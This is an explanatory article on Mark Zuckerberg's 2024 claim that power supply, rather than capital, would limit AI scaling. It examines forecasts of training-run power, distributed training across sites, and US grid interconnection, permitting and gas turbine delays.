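# Zuckerberg's energy bottleneck argument: whether power, not capital, limits AI scaling

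## What Zuckerberg argued

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the energy bottleneck argument on 18 April 2024 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024). AI companies were spending ever larger sums on the computers that train their models, and he expected a shortage of electricity to slow AI's growth before the spending stopped being worthwhile. He reasoned that a rich company can commit money quickly, while power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

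Meta released the first versions of Llama 3, a family of language models that outside developers can download and adapt, on the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Llama 3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* that the timing was deliberate. Zuckerberg had come to present a product, and his remarks about energy were answers to questions, hedged and not fully worked out. At the time, Meta trained its big models on two clusters (sets of connected chips that each train one model), which he recalled as having 22,000 or 24,000 chips each. Meta expected to have 350,000 chips in total by the end of the year, but many of its chips did other work, such as choosing which videos to show people on Instagram.

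### Some terms

Zuckerberg said "energy" throughout, but he was worried about power, the rate at which energy is used. His concern was whether one site can get enough electricity at once and keep getting it for as long as the chips run. He gave every figure in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), which are units of power. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data center that draws 150 MW for a day uses 3,600 megawatt-hours of energy.

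Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, by running the model over a huge body of text and correcting its errors. Inference is using the finished model to answer people's requests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which depends on how many chips the company has, how fast they work and how long they run. A company that wants ten times the compute without waiting ten times as long therefore needs many more chips or much better ones, and the power drawn by chips running at the same time adds up.

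Companies enlarge training runs because larger runs have tended to produce better models. Llama 3 came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and a third with 405 billion was still in training. The 405-billion model already scored about 85 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with about 82 for the 70-billion model. The 70-billion model was still improving after training on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), though Meta had expected it to stop improving before then. Meta ended the training largely because it wanted the chips for work on Llama 4.

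A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits growth, so more of any other input alone would not help. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips but has power for only 60,000. Buying another 40,000 chips would not let it run any more of them. Once it gets more power, it can grow again until it runs short of something else.

### The argument in steps

Zuckerberg never set the argument out in one piece. Put in order, the steps from his answers are these:

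1. Scaling may well continue, and the chance is good enough to justify investing tens of billions of dollars, or more than $100 billion, in infrastructure.
2. The shortage of AI chips, which had held back even companies with the money to pay for them, is easing.
3. Capital has a limit too: the point at which putting in more stops being worth it.
4. Larger clusters will need sites of 300 MW, 500 MW or 1 GW, at a time when a big data center draws about 150 MW.
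5. Governments regulate power plants and transmission lines heavily, and building them takes many years.
6. So companies will run into the limit on energy before they reach the limit on capital.

A little notation, which is not Zuckerberg's, makes the logic plainer. Let *C(t)* be the largest training cluster that a company could build at time *t* with the chips it can get, *P(t)* the largest it could power, and *K(t)* the largest it would think worth paying for. The cluster it can sensibly build is the smallest of the three:

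*S(t)* = min{*C(t)*, *P(t)*, *K(t)*}

In the years before the interview, chip supply (*C*) was the tightest limit on AI scaling. Zuckerberg expected the chip shortage to ease and power (*P*) to become the tightest limit before capital (*K*) did. His claim is about the order of these limits and doesn't assume that the power supply is fixed, since it rises whenever a new plant or transmission line comes into service.

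Zuckerberg himself called the scaling step a bet. He told Patel that "no one knows" how long an exponential curve will run, and that nobody in the industry could promise that the gains would continue at the same rate. His conclusion depends on those gains. If bigger models stopped getting much better, companies would see less reason to pay for them, *K* would drop below *P*, and the power shortage would never limit scaling.

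Zuckerberg asked at what point it "stops being worth it" to put more capital in, not when the money would run out. The answer depends on expected future profit, which investors can reassess within a month, so *K* can fall much faster than *P* can rise. A shift in market sentiment could therefore change which limit comes first, even if nothing changes on the grid.

Zuckerberg said cautiously that the chip shortage was "sort of getting less", but smaller versions of Llama 3 would still have to wait because the 405-billion-parameter model was using all of Meta's chips. A few years earlier, when Meta lacked the chips to make its Reels video service recommend as well as TikTok, he ordered enough for that job and then doubled the order, expecting that another use would turn up. Ordering early helps less with a power shortage, because new power supply takes longer to get from decision to operation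 and the permits are not for sale.

The power supply itself is the least detailed part of his argument. He spoke of "many years of lead time" and of power lines that must cross other people's land. He thought governments regulated software more than most people in technology admit, but far less than power. He did not say how many years any project would take or when power would become the limit, and he did not separate permitting time from construction time. He ranked the obstacles and gave a plausible reason for the ranking, but the estimates have to come from other sources.

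It is also somewhat unclear whether he was describing the present or the future. He said companies were "going to run into energy constraints", which is a forecast. A few minutes later Patel asked whether there was anything even Meta lacked the resources to do, and Zuckerberg replied that Meta would probably build bigger clusters than it currently could "if we could get the energy to do it". That sounds like a shortage Meta already had. But he introduced the remark by calling energy "one piece", and he never said it was the largest obstacle at the time.

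### Money, time and distance

Patel asked whether the real shortage was money, and whether a company with $1 trillion could solve it by spending more. "I think it's time," Zuckerberg answered, adding that it depended on how far the exponential curves went. He therefore saw the limit as time rather than money. Permit hearings and new transmission lines take years, and a larger budget does not remove that wait.

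The reply is stronger for projects of that kind than for others. A company can sometimes shorten the wait by outbidding a rival for scarce equipment or buying a site that already has a connection, so *P* in the notation above depends partly on what a company will pay. Zuckerberg did not discuss this, but whether he was right depends a good deal on how far companies can pay to avoid the wait.

Patel's other objection was that, although a gigawatt is hard to find in one place, the chips could be spread out if distributed training works. Distributed training means training one model across several distant data centers. Ten 100 MW sites could then do the job of one 1 GW site, and 100 MW sites already existed. Zuckerberg called this "a big question" but did not answer it directly. He suggested instead that more of what people call training might come to consist of models generating synthetic data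 (text that a model writes for use in training), which he counted as inference.

The reply makes Zuckerberg's fourth step, on the size of sites, less secure than his general claim that AI would need much more power. In ordinary training the chips must keep exchanging results, so companies put them side by side. Copies of a finished model can generate synthetic data separately, wherever power is available. If that work grew to be a large share of the total, there would be less need for giant single sites, but the total demand for electricity would remain. Zuckerberg did not know how large that share would become.

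Zuckerberg said that nobody had built a gigawatt site yet and that it was "only a matter of time", though it would not happen the next year. He compared the scale to a sizeable nuclear plant used only to train a model. When Patel brought up Amazon's 950 MW site, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure what Amazon had done.

Some of the press coverage lost these qualifications. Data Center Dynamics reported that Zuckerberg had "confirmed" that energy constraints were now the largest bottleneck to building AI data centers, which is more than he said. The article added that such constraints had held back Meta's own construction, but its evidence was that Meta had scrapped half-developed facilities in late 2022 in favor of a new design for AI, which doesn't show a lack of electricity. It did quote his prediction that a gigawatt site would be built. Tom's Hardware's *AI GPU bottleneck has eased, but now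 power will constrain AI growth* overstated the easing of the chip shortage by calling the drought "basically over". The body of the piece kept the comparison with capital, but the headline dropped it, so someone who read only the headline could think Zuckerberg was describing a ceiling on AI rather than a delay.

### The doubt about an overnight leap

Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion, or fast takeoff, that some people who worry about AI expect. In this scenario, AI systems become good enough to do AI research, their successors do it better still, and their abilities increase sharply in a very short time. Zuckerberg told Patel that "all these physical constraints" made an overnight jump unlikely and that people would have time to adjust. Patel later asked why a model could not train on its own best output, improve, and repeat the process. Zuckerberg said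 it could, within the limits of its architecture, but the size of models would depend on how much energy companies could get and use for inference.

This is a bigger claim than the one about investment, and his evidence for it is weaker. A shortage of power slows the growth of hardware, but researchers, human or AI, can still get more out of the hardware they have. Llama 3 was an example. Its 8-billion-parameter version was nearly as good as the largest Llama 2, which had 70 billion, and a smaller model takes less power to run. Part of that gain required a very long training run. Still, limiting the size of models does not limit their abilities to the same degree. Zuckerberg's answer was that an 8-billion-parameter model would not catch up with the best models of several hundred billion. That is reasonable, but it leaves room for a lot of progress on a fixed supply of power.

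### What he said later

Zuckerberg and Patel returned to the subject in April 2025, in Patel's second *Mark Zuckerberg* interview (2025). By then Zuckerberg was taking automated research more seriously. He found the idea "pretty compelling" and guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on Llama, but he disagreed about speed. He said a gigawatt cluster "just takes time" because Nvidia has to get each new generation of its systems working reliably, and then engineers have to work out the networking, put up the building and obtain permits. He listed power last, from gas turbines or green sources, with "a whole supply chain" behind either.

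In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that energy would limit AI scaling before capital did, mainly because of regulation. A year later he described supplying energy as one of several slow physical jobs, and he put chips, which he had earlier described as less of a problem, back at the front of the list. His general rule was "solve one bottleneck, you get another bottleneck."

His best example came from Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate its experiments on how to rank ads and found that its staff already had more good ideas than it could test. The team was short of both computing capacity and users. Meta has three and a half billion people on its services, but each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of them to give a statistically reliable result. A machine that produced more ideas would not help until its ideas were better than those already waiting to be tested. This supports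 his case against a sudden leap better than anything in the first interview, because Meta had actually run into the limit. It does little to support the narrower claim that power is the limit to watch, since the example had nothing to do with electricity.

By September 2026 he was stressing a different shortage, that of skilled tradespeople. On September 1 he spoke by video to G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer (2026), he told them that Meta could not find the tradespeople it needed for its own data centers, and that the wider buildout would take "hundreds of thousands and maybe millions of jobs" in those trades. ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026) quotes him asking for "way more carpenters, way more electricians".

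He had political reasons to talk about jobs. The White House had organized the meeting, midterm elections were approaching, and polls showed most Americans opposed new data centers. But Meta had already started spending money on the labor shortage. In June it committed $115 million to a training program, America's Workforce Academy. Munis (2026), in *A 5-week course and a guaranteed job*, described the program as a response to a shortage that was stalling the company's AI construction. Graduates work for one of Meta's general contractors, according to Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026), which also noted that the program might soften local complaints that data centers bring few lasting jobs.

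Zuckerberg did not retract his earlier comments about energy. AFP summarized both his speech and Elon Musk's as calls for more data centers and the electricity to run them, but Musk made power the main point. He told the ministers to expect "a significant power shortfall next year" and said his company was building its own generation alongside its data centers.

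## How much power larger training runs need

Zuckerberg expected larger clusters to need sites of 300 MW, 500 MW or 1 GW, but he did not explain how he got from bigger models to those figures. He also left open Patel's question of whether all the power has to reach one site. Others have since studied both questions in some detail.

### From operations to watts

The power that a training run draws depends on how much arithmetic it involves and how long the company allows for it:

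power = training compute ÷ (run time × chip utilization × operations per joule)

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Dividing the total by the run time gives the speed at which the cluster has to work. Chips reach only a fraction of their rated speed, called the utilization, because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Dividing the required speed by the utilization gives the rated speed the cluster needs. Dividing that by the rated operations the data center gets per joule, after cooling and other overheads, gives the power in watts, since a watt is a joule per second. A longer run needs less power but the same energy, because the chips do the same work over more days.

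If utilization stays the same, the formula also works for growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run time × growth in efficiency)

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, made an estimate of this kind in August 2024, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It made another a year later for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit energy research organization. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the relation with rates close to historical trends. If compute grows 4x a year while runs get 26 percent longer and hardware gets 40 percent more efficient, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3x a year. Utilization in large runs is typically 30 to 40 percent and has shown no clear trend.

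The 2024 estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta was still training when Zuckerberg spoke to Patel. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 700 W. Servers and networking roughly double that power, and cooling and power distribution add about a fifth more, bringing the total to about 1,700 W per chip and 27 MW for the cluster. The run took 72 days and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 38 percent.

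Epoch AI assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.1x a year for six years, which gives a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 5,000 times larger than Llama's. It expected three changes to limit the power needed. Chips had been getting 28 percent more efficient each year, which comes to about 4x over the period. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gives roughly another 2x. Runs had been getting 20 percent longer each year, so by 2030 they would last three times as long, about seven months. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200 times, to between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6.

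The result is sensitive to each of these assumptions. The same amount of training needs about 17 GW if runs don't get longer, and 135 GW with none of the three gains.

Six gigawatts is about half a percent of US generating capacity, so the country as a whole could supply it, but it would be an extraordinary amount for a single site. Aluminum smelters are among the world's most power-intensive facilities, and a very large one in Bahrain draws 1.6 GW. All US data centers together averaged about 20 GW in 2024.

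The formula has no term for better algorithms because it starts from the compute a company decides to use. V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, on roughly 3 MW. Savings like that could in principle stop the growth in power, but they haven't so far. EPRI reports that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year for a decade, while companies kept increasing the total compute they used.

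### Why Aschenbrenner's figure was so much larger

Two months after Zuckerberg's interview, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast the growth of the largest training clusters in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and assumed tenfold growth every two years. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whichever chips provide it.

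| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
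| 2030 | 100 million | More than $1 trillion | 100 GW | More than 20 percent of US electricity production |

He called these back-of-the-envelope numbers and thought US natural gas could supply even the last of them. Still, 100 GW is about 17 times Epoch AI's 6 GW for the same year, a gap too large to be explained by rounding.

Most of the difference between the two power estimates comes from the number of chips. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster has 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put its 2030 run at "almost 20M", and its detailed calculation gives 16 million, so the chip counts differ by a factor of five or six. The rest comes from the power per chip. Aschenbrenner assumed 1,000 W per H100-equivalent in every year, while Epoch's 6 GW divided among 16 to 20 million chips is 300 to 375 W each.

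In both forecasts, the number of H100-equivalents in a cluster grows about 1,000-fold between 2024 and 2030, but Aschenbrenner starts from 100,000 and Epoch AI from the 16,000 that trained Llama. The higher starting point was reasonable for the largest cluster at the time. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on at least 100,000 H100s with a peak power of about 150 MW.

Aschenbrenner seems to have been too pessimistic about efficiency. He expected only limited gains once chips had moved to the lowest usable precision, and he allowed for a single reduction, from the 1,400 W he quoted for an H100 in 2024 to 1,000 W. Nvidia's next main chip, the B200, performs 62 percent more operations per watt than the H100, or about 27 percent more for each year between them, which is close to the older trend. But he also wrote that if an unexpected breakthrough came, he would expect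 companies to use the same power to do more computing. Better chips would then lead to larger models without changing the demand for power.

Even at the lower chip count, a single run in 2030 would need about as many chips as customers worldwide had received by late 2025. That total was roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

The 2026 row of the table has been about right for data center capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest operating site at about 1,037 MW in November, though a company may divide a site of that size among many jobs. The 2028 row looks much too high for any one site, since the largest site listed will have about 2.3 GW when it is finished that year.

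### The 2025 forecast

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI did the analysis for both this forecast and the 2024 one, so this update offers little independent confirmation of the earlier one.

The researchers projected that each year training compute would grow 3.6x to 4.9x, hardware efficiency 33 to 52 percent, and run length 10 to 20 percent. They drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6x a year, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. Their trend line stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. After five years, it would reach 4 GW at 2.2x a year, about 9.5 GW at 2.6x, and 16 GW at 2.9x.

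Their assumptions about compute and efficiency had hardly changed since 2024. The starting point was higher, because xAI had built a cluster that drew more than five times as much power as Llama's. They had also become more doubtful that runs would keep getting longer, and the 20 percent annual growth in run length that Epoch AI had assumed in 2024 was now the top of the range. Many runs already lasted about 100 days, and a company that trains for much longer risks finishing a model that its rivals have already beaten. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues had calculated in 2022 that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. A company that can't lengthen a run needs more chips working at once to do the same amount of training.

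EPRI concedes that the three factors depend on one another and that a limit on run length could slow the growth of compute rather than speed up the growth of power. It therefore also gives a simpler projection, which continues the historical growth in power of 2.2x a year and ends near the bottom of the range. The power capacity of leading AI supercomputers has grown slightly more slowly, at 1.95x a year, and at that pace the largest run would need between 2 and 3 GW in 2030.

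All of these projections reach gigawatts if companies keep scaling. The top of the range is much less certain, because it depends on fast growth in compute along with slow gains in efficiency and run length. EPRI forecast how much power companies would want but did not model whether anyone could supply it. Zuckerberg argued that companies would not get the power in time.

### One site or several

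Patel had suggested that ten 100 MW sites might do the work of one 1 GW site. The simplest way to do this is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model. At each training step, the sites divide a batch of text among themselves. Each site computes a gradient, a set of numbers that describes how to change the model's parameters to fit its share of the text better. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. Chips that have to exchange results more often, for instance because they share a single calculation, stay within one site.

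The exchange takes time, and the chips may have to wait for it. In the ring network that Epoch AI considered in 2024, where each site passes data to its neighbors, the time is roughly:

time per exchange = 2 × (size of the gradient ÷ bandwidth) + latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries each second, and latency is the delay while the signal travels. Latency matters little here, even though the speed of light in glass sets a minimum for it. Epoch AI assumed an 11,000 km fiber ring joining the main US data center hubs. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around it, and each exchange needs two circuits, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, 240 million updates fit in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, this would be enough for a run 300 times larger than the one projected for 2030.

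Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Exchanging the gradient of a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds through a single network switch of the best kind available in 2024. This would cap a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well short of the projected 2 × 10²⁹. But a company can put many switches on each link, and switches keep improving. Epoch AI expected links to carry 4 to 20 petabits (million billion bits) per second by 2030, enough for at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

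It therefore predicted that power would limit distributed training before the network did. It estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW in 2030, and even at 5 GW a training run would have to last more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For a run spread across the United States, it estimated 2 to 45 GW, with a best guess of 8 GW.

The best guess assumes that US data center capacity will grow from 40 GW to 90 GW and that uses other than AI will take 60 GW of that. It also assumes that the AI company with the largest share will get a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80 percent of its share to one run. Because the 30 GW is the difference between two large projections, a small error in either changes it a lot. If total capacity reached 100 GW, for example, AI would have a third more power.

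In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, described a network of 23 data centers that would draw 10 GW in total. Each would sit beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare in the eastern half of the United States, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them. Sevilla and Troynikov doubted that these particular plants would have that much spare power in practice, and used them to show roughly where power might be available.

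In the design, each batch takes about five seconds to process. Exchanging the gradient of a model with 72 trillion parameters takes about 220 milliseconds, over links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than Epoch AI's earlier 6 GW run, because the design uses chips already on sale in 2025 and a much shorter run.

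The speed and cost of distributed training depend heavily on batch size. The design uses batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a figure extrapolated from published research, while the largest that DeepSeek used for V3 was 63 million. With batches that small, the cluster would have to make an update about every 0.27 seconds, and waiting 220 milliseconds each time would nearly double the length of the run. More bandwidth could cut the wait to a minimum of about 25 milliseconds, and the chips can do some of the exchange while they compute. Smaller batches would therefore make distributed training slower and more expensive but would not rule it out.

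Companies have already split training between sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Sevilla and Troynikov nevertheless expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. With a single campus, a company has fewer network links that can fail, doesn't need permits in many places, and can use any future training method that needs more communication than distant sites could manage. They thought companies would link sites only when they had no better option, probably for runs above 10 GW, with each site drawing from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes such a run as ten blocks of about a gigawatt each.

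Zuckerberg was therefore right that companies would prefer to build one large site, but they don't strictly need to. A company that can't find 5 GW in one place can look for ten sites with 500 MW each. It still needs 5 GW in total, and each site would be larger than the 150 MW data centers that Zuckerberg called big in 2024.

### Everything besides the largest run

AI companies use computing power not only for final training runs but also for experiments, models they never release and answering users' requests (inference). In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that final runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of the AI industry's power.

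A forecast for the largest run is therefore a poor guide to the industry's total power needs. EPRI expected AI data centers to need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, about half in the United States, and assumed they had about 10 GW in 2025. That starting figure now looks low, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 GW by the last quarter of that year. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

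Much of this other work does not need one enormous site. A company can answer users' requests from wherever it has chips and power. Zuckerberg had guessed that generating synthetic data would become a larger part of training. Sevilla and Troynikov similarly expected much of a 10 GW cluster's work to be synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Both kinds of work are easier to split across separate sites than ordinary training is.

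Demand for power also continues after a training run ends. The chips cost too much to leave idle, so the company uses them for other work. A utility that agrees to supply 1 GW for a 100-day run should therefore expect to keep supplying most of that power for years.

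## Why new power takes years, and the ways around the wait

A company that asks a US utility for 1 GW has to wait for a grid connection and for enough generating capacity to supply it when demand peaks. The connection usually comes sooner. According to *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (Graf, 2026), a data center can connect in two to three years, while a new power plant takes at least four years and may take more than six. Graf is chief economist of PJM, which runs the largest US grid.

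### From application to power

The grid operator first models power flows at peak demand with the proposed plant or data center added, and looks for equipment that would overload. The applicant receives an estimate of what the upgrades will cost and decides whether to continue. If it does, the operator plans the physical connection and quotes a price for it, and then they sign an interconnection agreement. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that power plants that signed in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months to reach that point, and that the median wait for the whole interconnection process rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023.

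Much of this delay comes from other applicants. Applying has been cheap, so developers file for the same project in several places, or before they have a customer. When one withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies of later projects, because those studies were based on upgrades that nobody will now build. One restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating. Only 13 percent of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025).

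The utility then builds the upgrades. New long-distance transmission lines take the longest, about ten years. Aschenbrenner complained in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that regulation and environmental review stretched projects that should take a few years to "a decade or more". Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, in *US Grid Constraints*, a 2026 report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, think these lines will come too late to help the current AI buildout and expect most of them in the 2030s.

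A new power plant also needs permits. Planning and permitting take at least three and a half years for plants with large spinning generators, such as gas plants, and two to eight years for solar, wind and batteries. These figures come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

Equipment shortages also delay new plants. In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the lead time for gas turbines, and for the large transformers that connect a plant to the grid, at three to four years, up from a historical norm of about 18 months. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that customers worldwide had ordered 110 GW of gas turbines by the end of 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70 GW.

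Manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember what happened last time. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed, and demand slumped again after 2016. The suppliers are cautious too. Only four Western companies make most of the blades, which need exotic alloys and very precise machining, as Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, explain. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host.)

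Construction comes last. A large combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, takes about two years to build and test once the equipment arrives. A developer can overlap some of these waits by reserving a turbine during the grid study, but it then risks a large deposit on a plant that may never get a permit.

Utilities can delay power even after signing an agreement to deliver it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers or circuit breakers are late. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay, even though the customer may have put up a large financial guarantee.

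### How much of the delay is permitting

Zuckerberg blamed regulation above all. PJM records why developers with signed agreements ask to change project milestones. Embert (2026), in *Construction Metrics*, attributes 29 percent of changes from January 2023 to January 2026 to permitting and 23 percent to supply-chain delays. Transmission owners caused another 11 percent, and testing or late grid power for testing caused 9 percent. The remaining 28 percent had mixed causes, including land, contractors and some equipment problems.

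Permitting was therefore the largest cause, but it accounted for well under half of the changes. Its lead was small in 2025, with 40 requests over permitting and 36 over equipment, according to an update that Embert presented in May 2026.

These figures count requests, not months lost. They also leave out the years before a developer signs an agreement, as well as most abandoned projects. Since 2020, developers in PJM have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this largely to refused permits, late equipment and financing that fell through.

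Zuckerberg's complaint looks stronger if regulation includes the interconnection process, which grid operators run under federal rules. New gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years from application to agreement, according to a study that Lahvis and colleagues cite. PJM has since begun studying projects in groups and demanding larger deposits, and it designed the new cycle to take one to two years. But even with every permit, a developer would still wait three or four years for a large turbine.

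### Is electricity short, or only the connections?

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to get it to where customers need it. Operators size the grid for a few hours of peak demand, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024. On every US grid, the combined capacity of power plants waiting to connect exceeds peak demand. The magazine mainly proposes auctioning places in a faster study process, so that serious projects don't wait behind speculative ones.

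SemiAnalysis sees a shortage of generation as well. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate how much more demand a grid can take on, which they call headroom:

headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited capacity, also called firm capacity, is the power a grid operator can count on when the grid is under most strain. Solar panels may produce nothing on a winter evening, so 100 MW of solar counts for far less than 100 MW. Each new solar farm also adds less accredited capacity than the one before, because solar farms all produce at the same time of day.

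In PJM, for example, the auction for the year starting in June 2027 secured 134,478 MW of accredited capacity. That left a reserve margin of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent, a shortfall of about 6.5 GW. Nationwide, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 but barely 15 GW a year of new firm capacity, which also has to serve factories and other users. They expected headroom to turn negative by 2027, with little relief from new gas plants before 2028. Negative headroom means that the grid can't take on another large customer without becoming less reliable for everyone, though it doesn't mean a blackout.

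The national figure deserves some caution because SemiAnalysis sells access to the model behind this forecast and advertises it throughout the report, so it gains from a dramatic result. But the PJM shortfall is a public auction result, and the body that monitors grid reliability in North America has warned of shortages over the next decade in 13 of its 23 areas.

Most of this disagreement comes from looking at different times of the year. For most of the year, power plants could generate much more than people use, as Works in Progress says. On the hottest and coldest days they have little to spare, and a data center that runs around the clock needs power on those days too. The slow queue also helped cause the shortage of firm capacity, because plants can't supply power until they are connected. But faster studies alone won't end the shortage. According to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects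 Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), PJM had 51 GW of generation with signed agreements in August 2026, but state permitting or supply-chain backlogs were slowing many of those projects, and others weren't going ahead at all.

### On-site gas

xAI avoided most of this wait in 2024. When its first Memphis data center opened, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them as backup once the utility had finished the upgrades. Many were truck-mounted 16 MW machines that xAI rented, which avoided the factory backlog, and crews could install them in weeks. The company had a cluster of 100,000 chips running in four months.

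Other companies have followed. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, another SemiAnalysis report, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment at AI data centers by September 2026, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. They expected only about 3 GW of US data center capacity to be running on such power by the end of the year. The difference between these figures somewhat overstates the backlog, because a site needs more generating capacity than computing capacity. For example, a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is getting 2.3 GW of gas engines to cover cooling, breakdowns and maintenance.

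In December 2025, small turbines cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt and took one to three years to arrive. Piston engines cost about the same and took 15 to 24 months. By September 2026, the first open delivery slots for turbines were after 2030, and buyers were turning to engines. Some buyers bought another customer's place in line, which can cut the wait for a turbine from five years to about two. In one such deal, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

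Money can therefore shorten the wait, which qualifies Zuckerberg's answer to Dwarkesh Patel. But a company that buys a place in line only changes who gets the turbine first. The total supply grows when manufacturers expand, or when buyers find machines that nobody else wanted, as they did with engines.

Private power plants are also difficult to run and build. At xAI's Memphis site, the chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Building the plants takes skilled workers, whom Zuckerberg was already struggling to find for data centers. Engine plants need electricians, and large combined-cycle plants need boilermakers. The whole country has about 10,200 boilermakers.

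A company that generates its own power off the grid still needs permits. A simple-cycle gas plant needs a full federal air-quality review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides when running nonstop. With good pollution controls, a plant reaches that limit at roughly 260 MW, so a 1 GW plant is far above it. Air permits can take a year or more even in Texas, one of the quicker states.

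xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state let it run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit, an exemption that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW.

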